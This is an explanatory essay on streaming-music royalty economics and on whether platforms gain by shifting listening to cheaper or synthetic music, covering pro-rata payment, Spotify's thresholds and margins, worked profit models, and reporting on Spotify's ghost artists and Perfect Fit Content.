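# Why platforms have incentives to replace royalty-bearing human content with synthetic content

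## How do streaming services pay for music?

Music streaming services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music sell access to recordings that mostly belong to other companies. Spotify pays about two-thirds of its music revenue to the owners of that music. The standard payment method sets the total as a share of revenue, so under that method alone a service owes the same amount no matter which tracks people play, and a cheaper supply of music would not let it keep more of the money.

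### From the subscriber to the musician

Spotify's net revenue is what remains of subscribers' fees after taxes, card processing, billing and some sales commissions, according to its help pages. Spotify keeps about a third of this and puts the rest into the royalty pool, the share of a service's revenue set aside for rights holders. If a subscriber's monthly fee leaves €10 in net revenue, about €6.67 goes into the pool. Rights holders own recordings or songs and receive money when someone plays them. They are usually record labels, music publishers, or distributors, which deliver independent musicians' tracks to the services for a fee or commission.

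Advertising money from the free tier also goes into the pool. Spotify took in €4.487 billion from subscriptions and €482 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 (Houghton, 2026, *Spotify Q3 2026*). Nearly 500 million people on the free tier therefore brought in about a tenth of revenue.

A piece of recorded music involves two separate properties, the recording of a particular performance and the song itself, meaning the words and melody that anyone might perform. A band that records someone else's song earns recording royalties on it but no songwriting royalties, which the music industry calls publishing royalties. In its guide for artists, Spotify puts the split at around four-fifths for recordings and one-fifth for publishing, so the €6.67 divides into roughly €5.33 and €1.33.

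Spotify pays the label or distributor, which then pays the musician under a private contract that Spotify does not see. Under a traditional deal, the label typically keeps the larger share in return for marketing and promotion. Other labels split the money evenly, and a musician who self-releases through a distributor can keep nearly all of it after fees. A musician who took an advance may receive nothing until the label has earned the advance back. Two musicians with the same number of plays can therefore earn very different amounts, and complaints about low streaming income may be about the label's terms rather than Spotify's payments.

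### Who sets the price

Labels and streaming services negotiate the price of recordings, and the exact terms are confidential. The Pudding (2022), a site that publishes illustrated explainers, noted this about the split between platforms and rights holders.

Songs work differently, at least in the United States, where the law lets a service use a song without the writer's individual permission if it pays a rate set by a panel of judges. This payment is called a mechanical royalty, a name from when it covered mechanical copies such as records. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023) set the headline rate at 11.4% of a service's revenue for 2018, rising in steps to 15.1% for 2022. The rate is "all-in", meaning the service subtracts what it pays for the right to perform the same songs publicly from this amount before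 paying the mechanical royalty.

How a service counts its revenue matters as much as the percentage. The parties to that case fought for years over how to count revenue when a service sells music bundled with something else. In 2024, Spotify added audiobooks to its premium subscriptions. Part of each fee then counted as payment for books, and the royalty rate for American songwriters fell, as ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* reported, citing Billboard. So a royalty set by law can fall without any change in the law. A service still has the most room to bargain over recordings, because they take four-fifths of the pool and no statutory rate applies to them on a service where listeners pick the track.

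### Pro-rata payment

Nearly all large services divide the pool pro rata, paying each rights holder according to its share of all streams on the service. This share is called the rights holder's streamshare.

Suppose a service has €100 of revenue and a pool of €70, and three rights holders, A, B and C, supply all the music. Then a fourth, D, adds new tracks that attract 2,500 streams, while the others keep every stream they had.

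| Rights holder | Streams | Payment before D | Payment after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | €35 | €28 |
| B | 3,000 | €21 | €16.80 |
| C | 2,000 | €14 | €11.20 |
| D | 2,500 | – | €14 |
| Total | 10,000, then 12,500 | €70 | €70 |

A, B and C have each lost a fifth of their income, even though they have kept all their listeners. This is dilution, the fall in other rights holders' payments when new tracks take a share of the streams. The service keeps €30 both before and after D's arrival.

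The same table shows why there is no fixed price per stream. The average payment fell from €0.007 to €0.0056 when D arrived, without any renegotiation. Subscribers pay the same fee whether they play ten songs a month or a thousand, so if every listener played twice as much music next month, total payments would stay the same and the average per stream would halve. The figures of $0.003 to $0.005 per stream that circulate among musicians come from dividing the money by the plays afterwards, and ABC News explained why they mislead. The official per-stream figures for American songwriters work the same way. *What is a rate sheet?*, from the MLC, which collects mechanical royalties, describes a rate that varies by service, subscription type and period.

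Spotify defends itself with this arithmetic, arguing that its average payment per stream looks low because its customers listen a great deal, and that such customers keep subscribing. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show whether the royalty pool is large enough.

Streams from countries with cheaper subscriptions also lower the average payout per stream. Spotify runs a separate royalty pool for each of its more than 180 markets, and a subscription costs far less in some of them than in others. *Spotify Explains Why There's No 'Per-Stream Rate'* (Houghton, 2025) lists streams from emerging markets among the causes of falling rates, along with noise recordings, mood playlists and scams. A noise track that Americans play all night takes money out of the American pool, whereas a play in a low-price country only lowers the worldwide average.

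### User-centric payment

The main alternative, user-centric payment, divides each subscriber's money only among the music that subscriber played. For example, a service might have two customers who each contribute €7 to the pool. One plays rain recordings overnight, totalling 900 streams in a month. The other plays 100 songs, all by the Cocteau Twins. Pro-rata payment gives the rain recordings 90% of the €14, or €12.60, and the band €1.40. User-centric payment gives each €7. The service pays out €14 either way, so the choice of method changes how rights holders split the money but doesn't change the service's own share.

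Pro-rata payment can make fraud profitable. Someone who uploads tracks and plays them from fake accounts can collect more than the accounts cost, because the surplus comes from other people's subscriptions. Under user-centric payment, a fake subscriber who pays €10 can generate at most €7 in royalties. The musician who writes as dadadrummer (2026) argues that switching to user-centric payment would therefore remove much of the incentive to flood services with AI-generated tracks, and that human artists would then earn the same however many such tracks appeared.

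The first half of that argument is stronger than the second. Tracks that nobody plays would earn nothing, and paying for bot accounts would lose money, though this may not apply to stolen accounts. But a real subscriber who studies to generated piano music for hours a day would send the uploader the whole €7. Human musicians would be protected only as long as their own listeners ignored the generated tracks.

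dadadrummer argues that no big service has made the change because platforms, distributors and the major labels all profit from volume. Distributors profit directly, since they charge for the tracks they deliver. Spotify's gain is less direct, because an extra play brings in no extra subscription money, but dadadrummer claims that inflated listening figures impress investors. Spotify responds that it pays no royalties on the artificial streams it detects and removes them from its public counts.

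### Tracks that earn nothing, or less

Since April 2024, a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn any recording royalties. It also needs a minimum number of separate listeners, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, but the company keeps that number secret so that nobody can aim for it. The rule applies to each recording separately and is not retroactive, so a track that gets 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second earns royalties only on the 500. The rule does not apply to songwriting royalties.

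Spotify argues that the money was spread too thinly to reach anyone. Tracks below the threshold earned $0.03 a month on average, and distributors set a minimum for withdrawals. ABC News reported that DistroKid's minimum was $5.35, which the average track below the threshold would take nearly fifteen years to earn. Together these tracks drew 0.5% of streams and about $40 million a year, which Spotify now shares among the tracks above the threshold. Spotify says it makes no money from the change. *Spotify New Streaming Threshold*, from the copyright research centre CREATe, also summarises the policy as redistributing a pool of fixed size.

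This reasoning has a gap, though, because musicians withdraw money per account while the threshold applies per recording. Someone with a hundred tracks at 900 streams each has 90,000 plays a year, worth a few hundred dollars at average rates, and receives nothing for the recordings. dadadrummer puts the share of tracks below the threshold at 88%, which is compatible with Spotify's figure of 0.5% of streams, since most of those tracks have hardly any listeners. The rule stops people who upload generated tracks by the thousand from earning a few cents on each, but it does nothing against a generated track that gets onto a popular playlist.

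A second rule concerns functional music, meaning music or sound that people play for sleep, study or background rather than for the artist. Some uploaders had cut noise recordings into very short tracks and lined them up in playlists. Someone who plays thirty-second tracks through eight hours of sleep produces 960 streams, compared with 120 for four-minute songs. Spotify complained of "outsized payments" to such uploaders, as Fortune (2023) reported, and from 2024 it required noise recordings to run for at least two minutes. Recordings that meet this requirement still earn 80% less than other tracks, according to the distributor Soundrop's help page, *Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports*. The cut covers recordings such as white noise, nature sounds and silence, but a quiet piano piece for studying counts as music and earns the full rate.

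### Ghost artists and synthetic content

Much functional music comes out under names that listeners would not recognise, and some of these names are invented. An invented name used to release commissioned or stock music is called a ghost artist. The term refers only to the credit, so a human composer may still have written and played the music.

Synthetic content is music, images, video or text made wholly or mostly by generative AI. A generator is an AI system that produces such content on request. In music, "mostly" can be hard to judge. A singer who records her own song and uses AI to clean up the sound has made AI-assisted music. Someone who types a description into a generator and uploads the result has released fully generated music. Tracks with human lyrics but a generated voice and band fall in between, closer to fully generated music. Spotify has begun to show credits that list AI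 vocals, instruments, composition and post-production separately, using a standard developed by the industry body DDEX. These credits depend on what labels and distributors choose to submit, so a track gets no AI credit if its uploader discloses nothing.

None of this changes the payment for a fully generated track. If the track comes in through a distributor and passes 1,000 streams, its uploader is paid from the pool at the ordinary rate, like any other rights holder. That money comes out of the other rights holders' shares, as it did with D.

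### What Spotify keeps

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after royalties and the other direct costs of delivery. Spotify's was 33.0% in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of €4.969 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Spotify Q3 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's filing with the US securities regulator, called it a record for a third quarter. The highest margin for any quarter was 33.4% in the second quarter of 2026, which an executive announced on the call transcribed in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Spotify Technology SA Earnings Call* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025 the margin was 31.6%, according to Spotify's *Q3 2025 Update* (2025).

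Spotify's accounts suggest that it paid the music industry a little under 60% of its total revenue in 2025, not the 70% often cited in the press. TechRadar (2026), for example, reported that the $11 billion Spotify paid that year was 70% of its total revenue. But Spotify's gross margin was 31.6% in the third quarter, which means all its direct costs came to 68.4% of revenue, so royalties alone cannot have reached 70%. The lower estimate comes from dividing the $11 billion by a full year's revenue at that quarter's pace, about €17 billion or roughly $19 billion. Spotify's own "two-thirds" figure is a share of a smaller base, its music revenue after deductions.

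Spotify's margin rose by 1.4 percentage points in a year, which was worth about €70 million in the latest quarter. Podcasts, advertising and audiobooks all affect the margin, so the rise doesn't prove that Spotify is buying cheaper music. Cheaper music would raise the margin only if playing it reduced the total Spotify owes.

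## When does cheaper music raise a platform's profit?

A service with revenue of 100 and a royalty pool of 70 keeps 30. Whether it gains when a tenth of all streams move from existing music to new music depends on who supplies the new music and on what terms, if the number of subscribers and the amount they play stay the same.

In case A, outsiders upload AI-generated tracks and the service pays them the normal rate. The uploaders collect 7, a tenth of the pool, so everyone else's payments fall from 70 to 63. The service still keeps 30.

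In case B, a supplier accepts 30% of the normal rate, perhaps in return for good playlist placement. Its tracks earn 2.1 instead of the usual 7. The other rights holders get 63 and the service keeps 34.9, about a sixth more than before.

In case C, the service owns the new music and pays nobody when people play it. If the contracts count those streams in the total, the other rights holders have 90% of streams and receive 63, so the service keeps 37. If the contracts exclude them, the other rights holders have all the streams that count, so they share the full 70 and the service gains nothing from its own music.

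| Case | Service keeps | New supplier gets | Other rights holders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30 | – | 70 |
| A: outside tracks at the normal rate | 30 | 7 | 63 |
| B: tracks at 30% of the normal rate | 34.9 | 2.1 | 63 |
| C: the service's own tracks, counted | 37 | – | 63 |
| C: the service's own tracks, not counted | 30 | – | 70 |

The other rights holders lose the same 7 whether the money goes to an uploader, the platform or both. A fall in musicians' payments alone therefore doesn't show that a platform has profited.

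### Which streams count

Under a leaked 2011 contract, Sony Music's basic fee was 60% of Spotify's monthly gross revenue multiplied by Sony's percentage of overall streams, according to Stereogum's *Leaked Spotify Contract Reveals Sony’s Streaming Rates, Advances*. If Spotify had $100 million in monthly revenue and Sony had a fifth of the streams, Sony would get $12 million. This formula set only Sony's fee and didn't require Spotify to pay out a whole pot of money, which the word "pool" suggests.

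Now suppose a tenth of all streams move to tracks that Spotify owns, and every label loses plays in proportion. Sony's share drops from 20% to 18%, and its fee drops to $10.8 million. The formula doesn't redistribute the missing $1.2 million to other labels, so Spotify keeps it. This gain depends on the contract counting Spotify's own tracks in "overall streams". If the contract counted only licensed streams, Sony would still have 20% of them and would still get $12 million.

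Outsiders cannot check which tracks current contracts count. The Sony contract ran for only three years, and Business Insider's *Here the key details from the secretive Spotify contract* recounts that Sony forced the technology site The Verge to take down its copy. Spotify (2026) discloses in its first-quarter filing that some of its licences contain "most favored nation" terms, which raise its costs if it gives a similar licensor a better deal. If one big label won a clause excluding platform-owned tracks from the count, labels with such terms could probably claim the same.

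A discount can even lower the service's profit if the discounted streams are left out of the count. If the supplier in case B takes 2.1 but its streams don't count, the service owes the other rights holders 70 and the supplier 2.1, and keeps 27.9. Under revenue-share contracts, then, cheap music raises profit only if it reduces the expensive music's share of the counted streams.

YouTube has applied an exclusion of this kind to other people's AI tracks. On 4 December 2026 it announced that fully AI-generated music could still earn advertising money but would no longer receive a share of the pooled subscription money (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). YouTube said that subscription money should benefit the people who make the music, which suggests that the other rights holders will share what the AI tracks used to receive. In the worked example, that would raise their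 payout from 63 back to 70, and the platform would still keep 30. If YouTube stopped paying for the AI streams but still counted them in the total, it would keep the 7 itself.

A platform can easily agree to an exclusion that costs it nothing. Music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make this exclusion, according to *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026). Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's recorded music business dealings, said the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far, and declined to say how much AI music the platform carries. YouTube has therefore confirmed that case A happens, but there is no public figure for its size.

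Fraud is the extreme version of case A. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) includes the case of Michael Smith, who uploaded AI-generated songs and used thousands of bot accounts to play them. Under a pure revenue share, his fraud cost the services nothing.

Some free-tier contracts depart from a pure revenue share by paying the rights holder either a percentage of revenue or a set amount per stream, whichever is greater, according to the same Spotify filing. The Sony contract had a minimum of $0.00225 per stream. When that minimum exceeds the percentage of revenue, moving a million streams away from Sony's tracks saves $2,250, regardless of how the contract counts the replacement streams. Extra plays may also cost Spotify money on the free tier. Its gross margin there fell from 14% to 13% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, which Spotify partly attributed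 to an increase in streams.

### The size of the saving

When the cheap streams count towards the total and the service keeps the difference, a single formula covers every case:

saving = pool share × revenue × share of streams moved × (1 − relative rate)

The relative rate is what the new music earns per stream as a fraction of the normal payment. In case B it is 0.30, so the saving is 0.70 × 100 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.30) = 4.9. The saving would be zero for outside tracks paid at the normal rate (a relative rate of 1) and 7 for music the platform owns (a relative rate of 0).

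A low relative rate doesn't guarantee that the platform keeps the difference. Spotify pays no recording royalties on tracks below its 1,000-stream threshold, but it says it saves nothing because that money goes to other tracks.

At Spotify's current size, moving 1% of streams to music at 30% of the normal rate would save about €21 million a quarter. The past year's rise in margin was worth about €70 million in the latest quarter, so more than 3% of all streams would have had to move this way to explain all of it. That seems possible for a company with large playlists for sleep and study, though cheaper music is only one possible cause of the rise. The formula also treats all streams as equally valuable, but moving a stream in the United States saves more than moving one in a country with cheap subscriptions.

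Spotify tells investors that its costs reflect "discounts provided by certain rights holders in return for promotional activities", which it groups under marketplace programs. In the first quarter of 2026, costs on the paid tier fell from 66% to 65% of revenue, and Spotify listed these programs among the things that held costs down. It does not publish the size of the discounts or the number of streams they cover, both of which are needed for the formula. Reporters have described a separate program, reportedly called Perfect Fit Content (PFC) inside Spotify, in which playlist music is supplied on terms that improve Spotify's margin.

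The worked example leaves out several other costs. Some agreements guarantee the rights holder a minimum payment, so the bill might not fall when streams move elsewhere. Spotify says the extra cost of these guarantees has not been significant so far under most of its agreements. Producing or buying the new music also costs money.

### How many subscribers can a platform afford to lose?

Cheaper music may also be worse, and some subscribers may leave. In case B the service keeps 34.9% of its revenue instead of 30%. Since 34.9% of 86 is 30, revenue could fall from 100 to 86, or by about 14%, before the swap stopped raising profit. In general, the break-even fall is the saving divided by the sum of the saving and the original 30.

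This tolerance is large because the service owes less in royalties when subscribers leave. When someone stops paying €10, the service no longer owes about €7 in royalties, so it loses only about €3. The tolerance is smaller when fewer streams move to the discounted music. If only 1% move, the saving is 0.49% of revenue, and the service can lose just 1.6% of its revenue before its profit falls.

With royalties at 60% of revenue and a gross margin of 33%, roughly Spotify's position, the break-even fall for a 10% swap is about 11%, compared with 14% in the worked example. The percentage that Spotify pays certain labels also depends on targets, which can include the number of paying subscribers and the rate at which they cancel, and it presumably rises when results are worse. If losing subscribers raised the royalty pool in the worked example from 70% to 71% of revenue, the break-even fall would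 drop from 14% to about 12%.

Spotify had 306 million paying subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue had grown by 16% in a year, according to Cobb (2026), in *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*. Losing 14% of those subscribers, about 43 million people, would cancel almost exactly a year's revenue growth. It is hard to believe that changing the background music in sleep playlists would drive away that many people, though the model can't be used to predict how listeners would react.

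A break-even based on this year's profit also makes the swap look better than it is, because a company that hopes to keep a subscriber for ten years should count the later years too. In its annual report for 2025, Spotify warns that any decline in the quality of its personalised recommendations could cause it to lose users. The warning appears in the part of the report where companies list almost everything that could go wrong, so it is weak evidence about how likely the loss is. Spotify also says in the report that it often makes decisions that reduce short-term profit when it thinks they improve users' experience. If managers follow that policy, they would stop well short of the 14%.

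Losing free listeners costs a platform less than losing paying subscribers. In the first quarter of 2026, Spotify's gross margin was 35% on the paid tier and 13% on the free one, so each euro of lost advertising revenue cost it about a third as much as a euro of lost subscriptions. But most of its paying subscribers start on the free tier, so losing free listeners would later reduce new subscriptions.

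### Paying once instead of paying per play

A platform can also buy a track outright for a flat fee. Suppose it pays a composer $1,500 for a piano piece and owns both the recording and the song. If an ordinary track costs the platform $0.003 per stream, the purchase pays for itself after 500,000 streams. At $0.00225, the minimum in the old Sony contract, it takes about 667,000. If the track reaches 10 million streams, the platform has paid $1,500 instead of the $30,000 in royalties it would have owed at the $0.003 rate.

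The comparison holds only if each stream of the purchased track reduces the royalties the service owes. If royalty calculations exclude streams of the service's own music and no licence sets a minimum payment per stream, the service owes the same royalties as before and doesn't recover the $1,500.

Composers may have good reasons to take the flat fee. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) sets out a model of contracts between musicians and a generative music platform, and the same reasoning fits a composer who sells a track to a streaming service. Each contract combines a fixed fee, *f*, with a royalty rate, *ρ*, on the uncertain sum of money, *v*, that the musician's work brings in. The contract is worth this much to the musician:

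*f* + *ρ*E[*v*] − (*α*/2)*ρ*²Var(*v*)

E[*v*] is the average amount the musician can expect, Var(*v*) measures how widely the amount might vary, and *α* measures how much the musician dislikes uncertainty. Take a composer who would keep all the royalties (*ρ* = 1, *f* = 0) and expects to earn $2,000, with a standard deviation of $2,000. If *α* is 0.0005, the uncertainty lowers the value of the royalty contract to the composer from $2,000 to $1,000. The composer therefore prefers $1,500 now, even though the royalties would bring in $500 more on average. Someone with savings would have an *α* closer to zero and might well refuse the $1,500.

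The model also includes the musician's alternatives to the platform, such as releasing the music independently. As AI-generated music improves, it takes listeners from independent releases and makes them worth less. If AI competition cuts the value of an independent release to the composer from $1,000 to $600, the composer would accept a little over $600 from a platform. This effect is an assumption of the model, not a measurement, but it implies that AI could lower the price of human music even on platforms that never use a generated track.

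Generating music reduces the flat fee to almost nothing. If a track costs $1 to generate and check, it pays for itself after about 333 streams. Ten thousand commissioned tracks at $1,500 each would cost $15 million and need five billion streams in total to break even, while ten thousand generated tracks would cost $10,000 and need 3.3 million. A platform that generates music can release thousands of tracks and ignore the failures, whereas one that commissions music has to guess which pieces will find an audience.

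AI matters much less for tracks that are already popular. When a commissioned piece gets 10 million streams on a big playlist, the $1,500 fee comes to $0.00015 per stream, a twentieth of the ordinary royalty. Replacing the composer with a generator would save only that twentieth, so a platform that can steer listeners to a few hundred commissioned tracks already has most of the saving. AI makes a bigger difference for music with small audiences, such as a playlist for one unusual taste or a track for a single listener, where a $1,500 fee would never have paid off.

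Low production costs also help outsiders, whose tracks save the platform nothing. Tidal, a smaller streaming service, found that 43% of the tracks delivered to it over 90 days in autumn 2026 were wholly AI-generated, according to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026). On one day in November, the share was more than 60%. Tidal's policy was already to pay no royalties on such tracks, but they kept arriving, perhaps because a distributor can send the same file to many services at no extra cost to the uploader. Tidal then announced that it would ban such tracks from 9 December. These percentages measure uploads, and the share of listening could be far smaller.

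### Podcasts

In 2019 Spotify spent $340 million on podcast companies, including Gimlet, a producer, and Anchor, an app for making shows. Jenkins (2019), in *Spotify Wants You to Listen to Less Music*, argued that Spotify wanted programmes it owned because it had to pay the labels royalties every time someone played a song.

When a subscriber swaps an hour of songs for an hour of a Spotify podcast, the labels still share the same percentage of the subscription. The same is true when a subscriber switches to a platform's own music, if that music doesn't count toward the royalty split. But Spotify can earn advertising money from the podcast, pay less under free-tier contracts that set a minimum per stream, and perhaps strengthen its position in the next negotiation with the labels.

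The cost to a platform of an extra hour of listening depends on the type of content. The payment terms here come from Spotify's filing for the first quarter of 2026.

| Content | How Spotify pays | Cost of more listening |
|---|---|---|
| Music, paid tier | Usually the greater of a share of revenue and an amount per user | Little change in the total |
| Music, free tier | Usually a share of revenue, sometimes with a minimum per stream | Can rise |
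| Audiobooks | Generally according to how much people listen | Rises |
| Podcasts that Spotify produces or licenses for a fixed fee | The cost of the show, spread over its useful life or the licence period | Almost none |
| Podcasts from other publishers with advertising that Spotify sells | Payments to the publisher | Rises as the advertising earns more |

A podcast that Spotify produces therefore has a fixed cost, like the piano piece it bought for $1,500. If a show costs €1 million and Spotify spreads that evenly over two years, it records a cost of €500,000 a year whether a thousand people listen or ten million. A podcast from an outside publisher can be expensive if it attracts a lot of listening and Spotify pays out much of the advertising money.

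In January 2023, people spent 3 million hours a day on Spotify listening to white-noise podcasts, which loop rain, waves or static for hours. The figure comes from an internal document that Bloomberg saw that year, which Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify could ban white noise podcasts to boost annual profit* summarised. Spotify had encouraged this listening by accident, because its recommendation software favoured talk over music and classed the noise as talk. Some of the podcasters could make $18,000 a month from advertisements that Spotify placed in their shows.

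Spotify considered removing white noise podcasts from its talk feed, banning new uploads and sending listeners to comparable programming that cost it less. *White Noise Podcasts on Spotify* quotes Bloomberg's report of a document that put the gain at €35 million ($38 million) in gross profit a year. Spread over 3 million listening hours a day, that is about three euro cents an hour. Someone who slept eight hours a night to one of these podcasts would account for about €93 a year, which helps explain why Spotify calculated the gain.

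News outlets gave different but compatible explanations for the gain. TechRadar's *Spotify white noise podcasters can make $18k a month* pointed to the advertising money that Spotify paid to podcasters, while Popular Science's *Spotify considered axing white noise podcasts to save $38 million* emphasised the advertising revenue that Spotify was missing. The document is good evidence that Spotify had estimated the profit from moving listeners to a cheaper substitute. It is not evidence of a plan to replace the podcasts with ghost artists or synthetic content, because it did not specify what the comparable programming was.

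Spotify replied that the proposal "did not come to fruition" and that white-noise podcasts remained on the service. But some podcasters told reporters that episodes had vanished. One creator said that an episode disappeared for about three weeks, losing around 50,000 downloads a day, and that another disappeared for ten days. A technical fault or an ordinary moderation decision could explain both disappearances.

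## What is known about Spotify's ghost artists?

Spotify says it never carried out its plan to move white-noise listeners to cheaper programming. Reporters have found far more evidence about its mood playlists, which have included music by ghost artists for about a decade. Epidemic Sound, a Swedish company that supplies some of this music, has confirmed that its composers work under invented names. Spotify denies that it created the artists and says its editors choose music because listeners like it.

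### The first reports

On 31 August 2016, the trade news site Music Business Worldwide reported in *Spotify is making its own records… and putting them on playlists* that Spotify had been paying producers to make tracks for its own playlists. The producers got a flat fee and their studio costs, and Spotify kept the copyright in the recordings. The tracks, mostly instrumental jazz, "chill" music or quiet piano, appeared under invented names. The site knew of five with more than 500,000 streams each. It had promised its sources not to publish the names, so others could not check the story.

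The sources said Spotify saw the project as an experiment and wanted control over the quality of its playlists. It also had reason to want cheaper music, because it was out of contract with all three major labels and was fighting them over the 55% of revenue it paid for recordings.

Spotify at first declined to comment. In July 2017, after the culture site Vulture repeated the story, it denied ever creating "fake" artists and said that it owned no rights and paid recording and songwriting royalties on every track in its playlists. In a longer version of the statement, printed in BetaNews' *Spotify denies creating and promoting 'fake artists' but the evidence is mounting* (2017), Spotify added that it paid royalties on this music "just like we do on every other track".

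Music Business Worldwide replied with a list of 50 names that it believed were invented. Their tracks had more than 520 million streams in total, and the names appeared repeatedly on Spotify's own playlists. The site had looked for acts with millions of streams from a few tracks but no website, social media accounts, manager or music on rival services. This evidence was circumstantial, but The Independent's *Spotify denies creating 'fake artists' for its playlists* (2017) checked some of the names and got the same result. For example, The 2 Inversions, who had 10.3 million streams and shared the Ambient Chill playlist with the composer Max Richter, appeared to have no online profile.

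Music Business Worldwide estimated that 520 million streams would normally earn rights holders more than $3 million. Even if Spotify had paid nothing for the tracks, it would have saved only a few million dollars, compared with its $600 million loss in 2016. But the list of 50 names was only a sample, and their streams kept growing. Nearly two years later, *Ever get the feeling you’ve been cheated?* counted 2.85 billion streams for them. That was probably an undercount, because Spotify's public pages showed figures for no more than ten tracks per artist.

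### Epidemic Sound

Readers of the site looked up the tracks in databases of songwriting credits. Music Business Worldwide reported in *So… who's actually behind Spotify's fake artists?* that two of the tracks were in the database of BMI, which licenses songs in the United States, with the Swedish producers Andreas Romdhane and Josef Svedlund among the writers. The pair had made the music for at least eight of the artist names.

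Epidemic Sound, which sells background music for videos and television, was a much larger supplier. Its chief executive, Oscar Höglund, confirmed that its composers were behind many of the names, and Music Business Worldwide's *Why Spotify’s fake artists problem is an Epidemic. Literally* printed his statement in full. He said that Spotify had not commissioned the music and that its curators picked the tracks for their quality. That November, responding to the charge that Epidemic was undercutting other labels, he said there was "no special deal", according to RightsTech's *Those ‘Fake Artists’ on Spotify?* (2017).

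Epidemic buys its composers' rights outright, and it told the site that it owned all the rights to this music. Spotify had therefore told the truth when it said it didn't own these recordings. Epidemic's reply doesn't refute the 2016 story, because that story may have concerned other tracks. The dispute then turned to what Spotify was paying Epidemic. The site suspected a single upfront payment or a cheap subscription but admitted that it didn't know. Epidemic said it split its Spotify revenue equally with its composers, which implies that Spotify paid it something as the streams came in.

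The site also found it suspicious that every invented name it could find had been on a Spotify playlist. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who searches for ghost artists by starting with popular playlists will miss the ones who never got onto a playlist. The tracks' absence from other services is harder to explain, since a supplier relying on quality alone would presumably want its music on Apple Music and YouTube too.

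The people who made the music objected to the word "fake". Stereogum's *“Fake” Artist Discusses His Controversial Pseudonymous Songs For Spotify* reported that Peter Sandberg, a 27-year-old Swedish composer with numerous pseudonyms, told The New York Times the word was unfair. Some listeners liked the tracks enough to ask where to buy them.

### Firefly and Johan Röhr

In March 2022 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter obtained a list of 830 artist names linked to Firefly Entertainment, a label in the city of Karlstad. At least 495 had music on Spotify's own playlists, though the reporters checked only 100 of the several thousand. They then searched the register of STIM, the Swedish society that collects songwriters' royalties, and found that about 20 songwriters had written the music for more than 500 of the names. One had written for 62.

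Music Business Worldwide's *Remember Spotify's fake artists?*, which summarised the investigation in English, added that Firefly's revenue had risen tenfold in three years to more than 65 million kronor, about $7 million. Dagens Nyheter also reported that one of Firefly's founders was close to a former Spotify executive who had been responsible for playlist strategy. Firefly's chief executive denied that this connection affected its business and said the company had no relationship with Spotify that could influence the playlists.

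Another Swedish newspaper, Svenska Dagbladet, reported the same month that in 2015 Spotify had directly commissioned the musician Christer Sandelin to make instrumental music for its chill-out playlists. Sandelin's label, Chillmi, later released 2,500 tracks, which had passed 2.5 billion streams by 2022. Music Business Worldwide took this report as confirming its own 2016 story. The report supports the claim that Spotify commissioned tracks but does not establish whether Spotify owned them.

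Two years later Dagens Nyheter identified Johan Röhr, who had worked as a conductor on pop tours, as the composer behind what it called the world's most listened-to network of these artists. Röhr had released more than 2,700 songs under 656 invented artist names. The songs had about 15 billion streams, more than Michael Jackson's. Röhr's music was on at least 144 official playlists and made up more than a fifth of the tracks on eleven of them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *This ‘secret’ composer is behind 650 fake artists on Spotify*. On Stress Relief, a playlist with 1.45 million followers, 41 of the 270 songs were Röhr's.

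Röhr's label, Overtone Studios, belongs to Epidemic Sound. Its chief executive confirmed the pseudonyms but said that many were inactive and that the label had cut the number of profiles releasing music. Spotify responded that this music sits mainly in its Focus section, "which limits competition with artists from traditional genres in popular music". This limits competition for places on playlists, but sleep music still reduces what rock bands earn under pro-rata payment.

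Complete Music Update's *Mood music maker scores fifteen billion streams* (2024) saw no reason for anger. Röhr had filled a gap in the market, and musicians have always used other names (Prince had at least half a dozen). The major labels use their famous catalogues to negotiate better rates, so a mood-music label might reasonably accept a lower rate in return for more plays. This is a good defence of the label but a weaker one of Spotify, which marketed its playlists as the work of expert editors, so a rival label with a better piano track couldn't have known that royalty rates might affect which tracks were chosen.

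### Perfect Fit Content

*Mood Machine* (2025), by Liz Pelly, an American journalist who began covering Spotify in 2016, gives the fullest account of how these tracks reached the playlists. According to the British magazine Prospect, she spoke to former employees and other insiders and gained access to Spotify's internal Slack channels.

In her account, Spotify changed its view of what it was selling after research it commissioned around 2012 showed that most of its users wanted to press play and leave the music running. She described this research in *The Perfect Playlist Problem*, an episode of the podcast Phantom Power. In 2013 Spotify bought Tunigo, a company that made playlists for moods and activities, and Tunigo's staff became its first in-house editors. Someone who plays Deep Focus while working probably doesn't know who recorded the current track, so an editor can replace one piano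 piece with another with few complaints.

Pelly reported that from 2017 Spotify used this freedom to cut costs by making deals with production companies that were already paying musicians to write stock music. The suppliers included Epidemic Sound, Firefly, Catfarm Music and Hush Hush. Spotify paid them lower royalties than usual and called their music Perfect Fit Content, or PFC.

A former employee told Pelly that by 2017 the dashboards Spotify's editors used to track their playlists included a figure for music "commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins". Editors already watched how often listeners skipped or saved a song, and now they could also see how much of a playlist came from cheaper suppliers.

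Pelly told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that senior executives and programming managers drew attention to these tracks in internal conversations and encouraged editors to add them. Most editors were unhappy about this because they took pride in knowing the music. Some staff also thought it unfair that a few pop songwriters were replacing so many other artists. Spotify eventually hired a new team to handle PFC, and its members paid more attention to data than to taste.

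By 2023, over 100 official playlists consisted almost entirely of PFC. Pelly based this figure on charts and messages that staff had shared on Slack, according to the passage of her book quoted in TechYes' *Spotify streaming book mood machine*. KQED's presenter said that hundreds of playlists were more than 90% PFC, but she or he probably confused the playlists full of PFC with the several hundred that the PFC team was monitoring.

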